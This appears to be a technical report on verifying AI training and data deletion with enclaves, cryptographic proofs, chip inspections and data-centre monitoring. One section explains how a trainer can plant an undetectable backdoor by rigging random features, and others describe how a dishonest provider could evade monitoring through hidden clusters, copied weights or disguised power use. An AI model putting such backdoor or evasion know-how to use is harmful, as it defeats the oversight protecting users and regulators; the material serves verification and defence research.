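Anyone who wants to compute the expected measurement independently has to build the training software from source and get exactly the same files as the provider. Ordinary build tools often insert dates or folder names, so two builds of the same code can have different hashes. The provider has to remove every such difference across a very large body of software. The Blackwell training runs relied on an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and two specialised training libraries, one of them still a development version.

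The provider then can't change this software freely, because every update, including a security fix, alters the measurement, and the verifier has to review the new version before accepting it. This is awkward because confidential computing still depends on recent patches for its speed. The patch that reduced the single-GPU slowdown from as much as 39% to less than 1% was not yet standard in common model-serving software.

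Supervised GPUs have a similar problem. Before training starts, Ge and colleagues must measure how much the results of a particular GPU and a particular enclave differ when both compute honestly. They must repeat the measurements if the GPU family or the enclave's reference software changes. The limits on acceptable differences also depend on the length of the run. If the limits are too tight, the enclave will stop an honest run, possibly after weeks of work. Ge and colleagues aim for at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of this happening, but could estimate that chance on a fresh run for only one of their tasks.

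Engineers also lose some of their tools. NVIDIA's profiler shows which operations take up GPU time, but it can't trace them in confidential mode, because detailed timings could reveal protected data. For the same reason, the GPU restricts its fine-grained timers, which sometimes return negative durations. Engineers can still time whole steps from outside, but without the finer detail it is harder to find out why a run has slowed down. In one early Blackwell test, a 2% slowdown looked like 16% because a GPU needed a restart.

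A provider has few suppliers. The systems described here combine a processor from Intel or AMD with a GPU from NVIDIA. Lee and colleagues list the H100, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 as having a confidential mode, while Ge and colleagues note that the older V100 and A100 have none. A company with thousands of A100s would have to replace them or pay for enough processors to supervise them.

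## Certifying an unlearning request inside an enclave

If an enclave can certify a training run, it can also certify the retraining that follows a deletion request. But the person who asked for the deletion also needs to know that the old model was trained on their data and that the provider has stopped using that model.

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes what a provider would have to prove and presents a system for proving it, built on Intel SGX. The paper considers a company that offers its model as an online service, so users see only the answers. Such a company could keep two models, delete the data from one and produce evidence about it, but still answer customers with the other.

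### What the provider has to prove

Let D be the training data, d the item to be removed, M₁ the old model and M₂ the new one. F is the training procedure, and G is the procedure for answering a question t. After the deletion, the provider has to prove that:

answer = G(M₂, t), where M₂ = F(M₁ without the parts that d affected, D without d)

Weng and colleagues divide the whole task into three properties:

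| Property | What the provider shows | Deception that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Target model correctness | The model in use before the request came from training on D, including d | "Deleting" the data from a spare model that never contained it |
| Unlearning correctness | M₂ came from the agreed procedure, run without d | Skipping the retraining or doing only part of it |
| New model correctness | Answers after the request come from M₂ | Retraining properly, then continuing to use M₁ |

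Because of the first property, the process has to start before training, so nobody can add it to existing models such as the ones Clarifai trained on OkCupid photos. The person also has to submit the data through the system, so a photographer whose pictures a company collected from the web would have no receipt to refer to.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a shop trains a model on its customers' purchases, and one customer later wants her record removed. The provider uses SISA, which splits the data into shards and adds each shard's data slice by slice. Her record is in the second of six slices. In Weng and colleagues' system, the following happens:

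1. Before training, the enclave computes a short fingerprint of every record and stores the fingerprints in a filter, a compact table for checking whether a record belongs to the data set. It signs the filter, and the customer keeps the signature as a receipt.
2. The enclave loads the slices from the provider's disk, checks each record against the filter, and trains. After each slice, it saves the sub-model to disk with a hash of the weights and a fresh random number, called the seed. The seed stays in the enclave. The enclave signs a statement covering the filter, this hash and the training program.
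3. The customer sends a test question. The enclave signs the question, the answer and the hash of the model that produced it.
4. When her deletion request arrives, the enclave removes her fingerprint from the filter, discards sub-models 2 to 6 and their seeds, and signs the new filter.
5. It loads sub-model 1, which never learned from her record, and trains sub-models 2 to 6 again without it. It then signs the new filter together with the new model's hash.
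6. The customer sends another question and checks that the signed answer carries the new hash.

The customer doesn't have to check all the intermediate sub-models, because the enclave checks each one before building on it. She does have to compare several signatures to connect the old model, her record and the new model. An enclave could put all of this into one statement in the style of Duddu and colleagues:

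Sign("unlearning", h(M₁), h(d), h(M₂), h(D′), h(T))

Here D′ is the remaining data, T the training settings and h a hash function.

Few customers will keep sending test questions for years, so Weng and colleagues add a second enclave on the provider's machine. It monitors the first, checks its signatures and issues a signed report if an answer came from the wrong model. A regulator can read these reports without access to anyone's data.

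### What the system needs

The version of SGX that Weng and colleagues describe as widely used leaves about 94 megabytes of protected memory for applications, and a newer version leaves 188. In their experiment, a single shard's data took up 133 megabytes. The system therefore stores the data and the sub-models on the provider's disk and keeps only the filter and an index inside the enclave. These add about 3 megabytes.

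A Merkle tree is the usual way to protect files on an untrusted disk, but every deletion would require recomputing many hashes. Removing a record took 0.037 microseconds with the filter and 12.6 microseconds with a Merkle tree. The comparison used 8-bit fingerprints, which are so short that the filter wrongly reports an absent record as present about 4% of the time. With 12 bits, the error rate falls to about 0.3%. The index also marks which records the enclave has deleted, which prevents most of the resulting confusion. Still, an ordinary hash would be better for comparing a copy of the data with the certificate.

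The time a deletion takes depends on which slice holds the record. Each sub-model trains in stages, adding one slice at each stage and training on all the slices added so far. If every stage has the same number of epochs, six slices take 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 units of work. Removing a record from the second slice requires repeating 20 of those units, and removing one from the last slice requires repeating 6. The average is 72% of the work for that shard, or about 14% of the work for the whole model with five shards, as in the experiment.

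A provider could avoid repeating this for every request by collecting requests for up to a month and then retraining once. Weng and colleagues say the UK's data-protection regulator allows that much time.

They tested the system on one shard, with 56,073 purchase records and a network of two fully connected layers. The model reached 95.14% accuracy, and removing a single record had little effect on accuracy. Saving and reloading sub-models took negligible time compared with training. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, names high computational overhead as a major obstacle for systems of this kind. The measurements don't show how high the overhead is here, because they didn't time the same training outside the enclave.

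### Why the provider can't change the batches afterwards

In the earlier forging example, batch A contained the disputed example (3, 5) and batch B did not, but both moved the weight from 2 to 1.8. The provider trained on A and claimed to have trained on B.

With an enclave, a claim to have unlearned (3, 5) needs a signature that covers both the data set without that record and the hash of the finished model. The enclave's signature on the old model covers the full data set, so it doesn't support this claim. The enclave signs a model with the reduced data set only after training that model itself, and during training it rejects any record missing from the filter. The verifier doesn't accept logs, so an edited log is useless.

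The signature in Weng and colleagues' protocol covers the set of records the program was allowed to use, which is enough to show that the removed record wasn't among them. It doesn't list the batches. A program could also commit to the batches and their order with a running hash, updated at each step in the same way as the registers in Intel TDX. If the enclave signs the final value, the provider can't later present a different list of batches.

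None of this stops a provider that chooses its batches in advance. The provider can ask for batch B, and the enclave will train on B, get 1.8 and sign a true statement. *zkUnlearner* makes this objection to both Weng and colleagues' system and the cryptographic one described below.

An enclave can close much of this gap fairly easily if the reviewed program draws the batches itself, though Weng and colleagues don't require this. The verifier would have to supply the random numbers after the enclave has signed the filter, so that the provider can't keep restarting the program until it gets a convenient batch order.

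Duplicate records also remain a problem. Weng and colleagues include the owner's identity in each fingerprint, so if two customers supply the same record, a request removes only the requester's copy. The certificate is then correct even though the model has trained on the other customer's identical copy.

### The same request with cryptographic proofs

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, addressed the same problem at about the same time without trusted hardware. Their provider keeps two lists of hashes, one for the records in the training set and one for all the records it has ever removed. Whenever it adds or removes data, it publishes hashes of the new model, the state of the training program and both lists. It also publishes a proof that:

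- the new model follows from the previous state by the agreed procedure;
- the list of removed records has lost no entries;
- no record is on both lists.

To show a customer that her record is out of the training set, the provider only has to show that it is on the list of removed records. This takes less than a second.

Eisenhofer and colleagues define security as a game that a dishonest provider wins by producing a complete series of proofs that users accept, even though a record removed in round k is back in the training set in a later round ℓ. They prove that no efficient provider has more than a negligible chance of winning if the hash function and proof system are secure. Weng and colleagues do not forbid adding a record again, although the enclave would have to sign a new filter.

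The guarantee applies to records, each made up of data and a unique identifier. A provider could invent a customer and submit the same data under that customer's name. A public log of all additions might reveal this, but Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an honest customer could also have the same data.

Someone also has to check every later round, because the record could otherwise return after the person stops checking. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest leaving this to an auditor. *zkUnlearner* notes that the published lists also show everyone how many records the provider removed and which positions they had.

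The two systems compare as follows:

| | Weng and colleagues | Eisenhofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has to trust | Intel's chip and the program in the enclave | The hash function and the proof system |
| Ways of removing data | Retraining the affected slices | Retraining, or either of two approximate methods |
| Main test | Neural network, 56,073 records with 600 entries each | Linear regression, 100 records with 10 entries each |
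| Measured cost | About 3 MB of extra storage; slowdown not measured | About 5 minutes to prove the retraining after 10 deletions |
| Which model answers questions | Covered by signed answers | Not covered |

The enclave handled more than 30,000 times as much data as Eisenhofer and colleagues' tests, which used 100 records. In those tests, proving the original training of a linear regression model took 4 minutes 32 seconds, and checking the proof took another 1 minute 36 seconds. For a neural network with only four hidden units, the proof took 24 minutes. Another version of the proof system cuts the checking to one second after some preparation by the user, but then even the proof for linear regression takes about 34 minutes. Anyone allowed to see the 100 records could repeat the training almost instantly.

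### Old states presented as current

Eisenhofer and colleagues' list of removed records can only grow, which protects against a provider that quietly puts a record back. An enclave is vulnerable to a related attack called rollback, in which the provider presents an old but genuine state as the current one.

Suppose version 7 of the saved state includes the customer's record and version 8 doesn't. The enclave produced both versions, and both are on the provider's disk. Every signature and hash in version 7 is still valid, so the enclave could load it and go on answering questions with the old model.

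Weng and colleagues prevent this by having the enclave delete the old seeds when it processes the request, so the hash of an old sub-model no longer matches anything in its memory. This works as long as the enclave keeps running. But the enclave loses its memory when the machine restarts, and it would reload any saved seeds from the same disk as everything else. The provider could then supply the old seeds along with the old model.

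The remedies all keep a record of the latest version where the provider can't roll it back. One is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can go up but never down. The enclave raises it to 8 when it processes the deletion and writes 8 into the saved state. After a restart, it compares the two numbers and rejects version 7. The software has to allow for a crash between raising the counter and saving the state, or the enclave will reject every version it has. A counter also protects only its own machine.

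A provider with many machines can publish the hash of each new version in a public log like the one Spoczynski and colleagues use to track models across companies. A customer's software accepts an answer only if its model hash matches the latest entry. This depends on everyone seeing the same log, because otherwise the provider could show each customer a different "latest" version.

The provider can also encrypt the stored model and leave the key with an independent service. The service checks an enclave's attestation and releases the key only for the current version. Once the service destroys an old version's key, the encrypted copy on disk is useless. However, an enclave that loaded the old version earlier still has the key in memory, so the service should either issue keys that expire or require the enclave to renew its permission regularly.

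In an attack similar to rollback, the provider runs two enclaves at once, one with the old state and one with the new. Weng and colleagues try to prevent this by including the enclave's identity in every fingerprint. But their appendix defines this identity as a hash of the enclave's contents at launch, which would be the same for two copies of the same program. The enclaves would need something else to distinguish them, such as a random number drawn at startup and entered in the public log.

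These measures govern only what the enclaves do. Weng and colleagues do not address copies kept outside the enclave, citing the cost of storage, though the saved sub-models in their experiment took up only 1.81 megabytes.

### When the provider edits the weights instead

*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) argues that most current enclaves have too little memory for large AI models. This is true of the SGX versions that Weng and colleagues describe, but confidential virtual machines and GPUs have far more memory, and Confidential.ai has trained a model with 41 billion weights on them. For a language model, the cost of retraining is probably the bigger obstacle. If an average removal takes 14% of the original work, one removal from a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $14 million. A provider facing that cost will want to use approximate unlearning, which changes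 the weights directly.

An enclave can certify this as easily as retraining, but the certificate is worth less. Return to the model with one weight, starting at 2 with a learning rate of 0.1, and train it on one example at a time. The example (3, 5) moves the weight to 1.7, and then (1, 1) moves it to 1.63. Now someone asks for (3, 5) to be removed:

| Procedure | Calculation | Resulting weight |
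|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | 2 − 0.1 · 1 | 1.90 |
| Amnesiac unlearning: undo the recorded movement of −0.3 | 1.63 + 0.3 | 1.93 |
| One step that raises the loss on the example | 1.63 − 0.1 · 0.33 | about 1.60 |

Amnesiac unlearning comes close but leaves the influence that (3, 5) had on the later step. The method in the last row runs training in reverse, increasing the model's error on the unwanted example. The original model predicts 4.89 for x = 3, slightly below the correct answer of 5, so increasing its error lowers the prediction to about 4.79. The retrained model would predict 5.7, so the method moves the weight further from the retrained value of 1.90. An enclave could truthfully sign a statement for any of these procedures.

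Eisenhofer and colleagues' system can prove both approximate methods, which are the quickest to prove but have the least certain effects. Amnesiac unlearning took 2 minutes 18 seconds to prove, and the method that raises the loss took 53 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 58 seconds for retraining. Amnesiac unlearning does less arithmetic, but the provider also has to prove that the movements it subtracts are the ones it recorded during training. An enclave would need the same check, since it would otherwise subtract whatever numbers the provider supplied.

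Certified removal, which Xu, Wu and colleagues describe as inspired by differential privacy, can provide the missing evidence. It relies on a theorem that limits how far the edited model can differ from a retrained one. For any set of possible models, the ratio of the probabilities that editing and retraining produce a model in that set must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities can differ by only about 10%. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that such a guarantee doesn't show whether the provider actually ran the algorithm. Attestation does show this, so the two complement each other. However, the theorems usually rely on assumptions about the loss that deep networks don't satisfy.

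Without a theorem, the provider has to test the result, and a pass is easy to fake if the test uses only the model's answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) passed such tests about 97% of the time without changing the model's internal state. They propose comparing the internal activity of the old and new models instead.

An enclave would be a good place for that comparison because it could examine both models without showing either to the verifier. Keeping the models hidden also helps protect the person who asked for the deletion. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* warns that someone with access to both the original and updated models may be able to infer or reconstruct the deleted data from the differences between them.

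## What a genuine attestation leaves unproven

Even if every chip works as its maker describes and nobody has stolen an attestation key, a provider can mislead readers with a certificate whose hashes and signatures are all correct. The certificate identifies a program, some files and a finished model. It doesn't show where the files came from, whether the program is any good, who picked the random numbers, or what the provider did on its other machines.

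### Where the data came from

If a writer asks a company to remove her novel, the company can delete the file containing it, and an enclave can truthfully certify that a new model was trained on the remaining data. But that data may still include reviews that quote the novel at length, a pirated copy with different line breaks, or summaries by an older model trained on it, none of which has the same hash as the deleted file.

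Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much overlapping text left in the training data matters after a passage is deleted. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model could complete exactly after seeing the first half. They then trained new models from scratch without those passages. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted text that shared shorter runs of words with a passage, the share fell to about 1%.

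Some of these passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data. Others, such as counting sequences, were predictable enough that a model could complete them without having seen them, so the 40% overstates the influence of the deleted text. Still, retraining from scratch is the strictest form of unlearning, and an enclave could have certified every one of these retrained models. According to *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), most approximate methods also fail to remove a sample's full influence if similar samples remain in the training set.

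A provider could also exploit this gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to complete a chosen text using data sets that shared no long run of words with that text. Building these data sets required having the text, so information about it entered through the choice of training data, which a search for copies doesn't examine.

Having suppliers sign their files is a partial remedy. A photo agency could sign each picture, and the training program could refuse any picture without an approved signature. The certificate would then show who had vouched for the data. This suits licensed collections much better than text gathered from the web. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, and cites research that found that licensing information was missing or ambiguous across widely used text collections. A signature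 also doesn't show whether the supplier generated its text with a model that had learned from the novel.

The enclave can also inspect the data, since it has to read all of it anyway, and sign the result without showing the data to anyone. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, present a system that answers similar questions after training. At every update it records a hash of the batch that lets a verifier check whether any given fragment of text was in it. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long with this record. (The fast version uses no enclave. It relies on a scrambled program on the trainer's machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't alter or imitate.)

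A paraphrase may share no fragment with the original, so a search for fragments would miss it. To find paraphrases, the program would have to compare meanings, and somebody would have to set a limit on how similar they can be. A strict limit might reject all other novels set in a boarding school, while a loose one would let a close retelling through.

Text written by a model is easier to trace if the company recorded how the text was made. In Spoczynski and colleagues' system, the record for a collection of generated text would point to the model that wrote it. But if the company generated the text outside that system, the enclave receives an ordinary file with no record of where it came from.

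### What the measured program does

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Suppose a training program silently skips any photo it can't open, and a provider with no intent to deceive supplies 2 million photos, half of them in a format the program can't read. The enclave hashes all 2 million and certifies the model. Everything in the certificate is correct, but only 1 million of the photos had any effect on the model.

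Someone has to read the source code to find such a flaw, so the provider has to publish it or at least show it to a reviewer. A reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the code gets the expected measurement, shows that the measured program came from the reviewed source, but it does not make the review more likely to catch the flaw.

Code is hard to review even when its author is honest, and a dishonest author may write code meant to mislead the reviewer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists two related problems as unsolved: checking what a program does when its author has tried to hide it, and detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs of training.

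The provider can make the review easier by limiting what code users can run. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), users upload only data and settings, and a fixed program trains the model, hashes the files and signs the record. The designers ruled out user code because anyone running their own code during training could falsify the record. Reviewers then have only one program to examine, but a company with its own training methods couldn't use the system. *AIBoMGen* suggests that enclaves could later allow a wider range of user code, but reviewers would then have to examine that code as well.

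Some flaws are discovered only after training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing a record of the training scripts, the versions of important libraries, the drivers and a hash of the random seeds, and tying it to the hash of the model file. If someone discovers a flaw in a library a year later, a verifier can at least look up which models depended on that library.

### Who chose the random numbers

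A company could run a carefully reviewed program on exactly the right data and still plant a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some learning algorithms, controlling the random numbers is enough to do this.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company trains it with the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. No efficient test can distinguish this model from an honest one, even if the bank has the training data, all the weights and the random numbers used in training.

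One of their proofs concerns a method called random Fourier features, in which the model's decision is:

sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the application as a list of numbers. Each gᵢ is a random list of the same length, gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and bᵢ is a random shift. The program draws all the gᵢ and bᵢ once and trains only the weights wᵢ.

Adding one half to the number in the inner brackets reverses the sign of the cosine. The dishonest company draws its random lists so that, for a secret list s, every gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. For example, if the number in the brackets was 0.1, the cosine was 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, adding s changes the number to 3.6 and the cosine to −0.81.

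The bank can't recognise the rigged lists unless it can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use such lattice problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a similar result for a simple neural network, under a different assumption.

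In both cases, training leaves the randomly drawn part of the model unchanged. In most modern networks, training changes all the weights, and nobody has shown that these backdoors would survive that. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can also work out the backdoor's key and use it.

Companies can plant backdoors by other routes, but not all of them offer this kind of secrecy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who control only the labels of the training examples. If training can teach a model the hidden rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can use the same training to learn the rule. The defender still has to obtain inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be difficult. Kaneko notes that the existing cryptographic backdoors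 use other channels, including the training randomness and direct changes to the weights. A reviewed program can rule out direct changes to the weights, but the provider must also be prevented from controlling the randomness.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. An enclave can also supply the numbers, as in Ge and colleagues' system.

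If neither side trusts the other's machine, they can flip a coin by message:

1. The provider picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The verifier sends a random number of its own.
3. The provider reveals its number, and the program uses the sum of the two as its seed.

Neither side can steer the result, because the provider chooses first and the verifier chooses without seeing the provider's number. If the provider dislikes the sum and refuses to continue, the verifier should treat the refusal as a failed check. The procedure takes almost no computation, so a provider has little excuse for leaving it out. It helps less when the provider also designs the training method, a case Goldwasser and colleagues leave open.

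### Runs and copies outside the record

Signed records cover only the runs that a provider chose to attest, not other models that it trained or copies that it made.

Attesting a single training run supports some claims better than others. "This model never saw your novel" is about one run. If the enclave started from random weights and searched the training data for the novel, other runs matter mainly because text generated by their models could be in that data. "We trained no model on your novel" and "no copy of the old model remains" are claims about every computer the company can use, so an attestation of one run can't prove them.

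Baker and colleagues study the wider problem for international agreements. They divide it into checking the uses that AI chip owners declare and ruling out undeclared uses, which could take place in known or hidden data centres. Attestation helps to check declared runs, but a verifier has to account for the chips themselves to rule out undeclared ones.

### Accounting for every large chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to do this for large training runs. (Chinchilla is the name of a language model.) The system would work as follows:

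1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting from the few factories that can make them.
2. At random moments, each chip's built-in software takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of it where the owner can't change it.
3. The owner keeps a training log for every run.
4. Inspectors draw chips from the directory at random, check them for tampering, and ask the owner for a log that explains each stored hash.

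The owner can't directly prove that a forbidden run never happened. But a hidden run on registered chips would leave hashes that the owner couldn't explain with an honest log, so the owner can support that claim by accounting for what the chips did.

The number of inspections depends mainly on the share of the owner's chips that the hidden run uses. For a run lasting a year, with inspectors looking for snapshots from the past 30 days, Shavit's formula reduces to:

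n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q · (1 − e^(−30f)))

Here n is the number of inspections per year, p the desired chance of catching the run, q the share of chips in the run, and f the average number of snapshots per chip per day. Shavit sets f to 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days, which gives a chip a 95% chance of at least one snapshot in 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 chips and a 90% chance of detection, his figures are:

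| Hidden training run | H100 chips needed for a year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as GPT-3 (2020) | 10 | 24,300 |
| Same size as PaLM (2022) | 82 | 2,980 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 314 | 771 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 4,030 | 60 |

Shavit estimates that the largest run would require very little inspection, while a run the size of GPT-3's would require inspecting almost a quarter of the chips every year. He estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 nuclear inspectors.

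A small fine-tune would probably leave no evidence. If eight chips work for six hours, they produce 0.2 snapshots on average, so there is an 82% chance they produce none, in which case inspecting all 100,000 chips would reveal nothing. More frequent snapshots would help, but each one briefly freezes a chip, and in a large run the other chips may have to wait for it. Shavit excludes small training runs and the fine-tuning of existing models from what his system can cover.

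The system also depends on checking the logs. As with unlearning, an owner who wants to forge a log has the true one to start from, and may be willing to spend more than honest training would cost to hide a forbidden run. Shavit leaves secure log checking as an open problem. Enclaves could help, since an attested statement would be better evidence for a declared run than a log that inspectors have to check by re-running training. They would not help with chips too old to have the security features enclaves need, or with chips that Shavit would exempt because they do other work, such as climate modelling.

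### Watching the buildings

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would monitor data centres from outside the chips. Some could work with existing hardware, and a failure in one chip maker's security would not defeat them all.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre by cable. The operator stores the data, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate, secure facility check that data against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device exists only as a design and doesn't address hidden data centres.

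Others measure a building's power use, which has a rhythm during a large training run because many chips calculate and exchange results in step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise they tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

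*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing to the GPU and compares it with the pattern of the declared work. The method flagged every kind of disguised training in the tests, but it also flagged undeclared non-AI work 99.8% of the time. A flag therefore means that the work was undeclared, and inspectors would still have to find out what it was.

All of this works only in buildings the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider hidden chips the weakest point of any such regime. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reveal most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling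 equipment, unless someone deliberately hides them. That threshold rests on one analysis, in which a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. By Shavit's figures, which assume perfect efficiency, it could repeat GPT-3's training in about 36 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory through any resale instead of looking for buildings. Tracking would gradually account for new chips, but not for those already missing.

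A dishonest company could also split the work between hidden and monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that violators would do forbidden research on small secret clusters, then use large, monitored ones for the main training run. Similarly, a company with a disputed collection of books could use a model on a few hidden chips to rewrite the books, then train openly on the new text.

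### Why a copied file escapes

Copying a model requires no training, so it causes no unusual power use and leaves no unexplained snapshot. Even a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. Shavit acknowledges that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs, which his system deliberately excludes.

Hashing a data centre's traffic wouldn't help much either. At 100 gigabits per second, a typical speed for such a link, the 810 gigabytes would take 65 seconds to transfer. If the link is fully used all year and the auditor makes 3,200 random checks, the chance of hitting any of those seconds is less than 1%. Limiting the size of outgoing transfers would work better, but it wouldn't stop someone from carrying the data out on a disk.

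Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work may reveal a copy that leaves no trace on a chip. Baker and colleagues include all three among their ways of checking compliance, but say it is unclear how well they work. An engineer who made a backup two years ago may also have forgotten it.

The most promising protection is to encrypt the model with keys held by an independent service, which also guards against rollback. Encryption has to start before training, because it can't help with a model that has ever existed unencrypted. Once the service has destroyed the old model's key, the provider only has to show that no copy of the key remains. This is far easier than showing that no copy of the model remains, because the reviewed software determines where keys can go. However, the provider could still query the old model extensively before the service destroys the key, then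 train an imitation on its answers.

### A false claim with valid signatures

Suppose a novelist learns that a company trained its chatbot on her three novels, and she asks the company to remove them. It has always trained its models in enclaves, using a program that outside experts reviewed, but it hasn't encrypted the weights. One engineer used the old model, M₁, to write 40,000 questions and answers about books, including hers, and the company added them to its training data. Another engineer copied M₁ to a machine with eight GPUs, where it summarises manuscripts for a publisher.

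The company handles the request carefully:

1. The enclave deletes the three files and signs a hash of the remaining data.
2. The verifier supplies a random seed, and the enclave trains a new model, M₂, from scratch.
3. The enclave signs a statement linking M₁, the deleted files, the remaining data and M₂.
4. From then on, the chatbot's signed answers carry the hash of M₂.

All the signatures are valid and all the signed statements are true. The company then writes to the novelist that it has removed her novels from its models.

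| What the novelist understands | What the signatures establish | What is the case |
|---|---|---|
| The new model learned nothing from her novels | The three files were not in the remaining data | M₂ learned her plots and some of her sentences from the questions and answers |
| The company has stopped using the old model | The chatbot's answers come from M₂ | M₁ is still summarising manuscripts |

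If the enclave searched the data, it would find answers that quote the novels but might miss those that paraphrase them. A record of where the questions and answers came from would expose the problem if the first engineer had generated them within the recorded system.

The copy of M₁ is harder to find. Shavit suggests that snapshots could also cover models that only answer queries, so the eight GPUs would hold evidence. Sixty inspections a year would probably catch a trillion-weight training run, but if the company owns 100,000 chips, they have a 0.5% chance of including one of the eight. The person who wrote to the novelist may also not know about the copy.

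## How the hardware anchor itself can fail

Chip makers built server enclaves to stop a cloud company's software from reading the data of customers who rent its machines. With a training certificate, the suspect is the provider, which may own the machine, keep it in its own building and have years to attack it, while the verifier may never see it.

### What the chip makers exclude

As *Proof of Cloud* explains, Intel and AMD assume that an attacker controls all the software outside the enclave. They also encrypt memory, so someone who pulls out a memory module can't read it. But their threat models don't cover active tampering with a running machine.

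Intel and AMD openly acknowledge that their protection against physical attacks is limited. Intel writes that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". AMD writes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that "physical vector attacks are out of scope". The assurance that comes with Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's products concerns software attacks. As Wombatech (2025) describes it, nobody can view or alter protected data even after taking over the server's operating-system kernel.

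Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. He is right about the way many people use enclaves, though not about what Intel and AMD promised. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that vendors leave physical security to whoever operates the machine, while many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting that operator, as training certificates do. The research systems that produce these certificates inherit the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks, and Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks on EVOLVE out of scope.

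Server enclaves are also weaker in this respect than the older ones in desktop processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up some protections to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The newer encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, and an observer can recognise repeated values. Training a large model needs the extra memory, but the change that provided it also made enclaves easier for their owner to attack.

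### Leaks and faults caused by software

Side-channel attacks can work without anyone opening the machine. They infer a secret from traces that a calculation leaves, such as its running time or power use. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExclaveFL* that Intel's quoting enclave keeps its attestation key in ordinary enclave memory, so a leak from that memory can let an attacker sign false statements. AMD keeps its root key in a separate security processor, but systems often use that key to certify other keys stored in enclave memory.

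Laminator suggests that an enclave could sign its answers with a key generated at startup, but anyone who read the key out of memory could sign answers from a different model.

Unmitigated Risk lists several software attacks on enclaves, including Downfall against SGX and CacheWarp against AMD's SEV-SNP in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler against Intel TDX in 2024. CacheWarp matters for training claims because it let the host corrupt computation inside a protected virtual machine, so a certificate could be genuine even though the calculation was wrong. AMD has since issued updates against CacheWarp and similar attacks.

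Software outside an enclave has also been able to alter its arithmetic. A processor has settings for precision and rounding direction, and the software that starts an enclave should reset them. In *Faulty Point Unit*, Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022) examined seven software packages for running programs in SGX and found that five didn't reset them properly. A package for enclaves on RISC-V, another processor family, had the same flaw. An ordinary program on the same machine could therefore choose the settings, and the team used this to make a protected image-recognition network repeatedly misclassify pictures.

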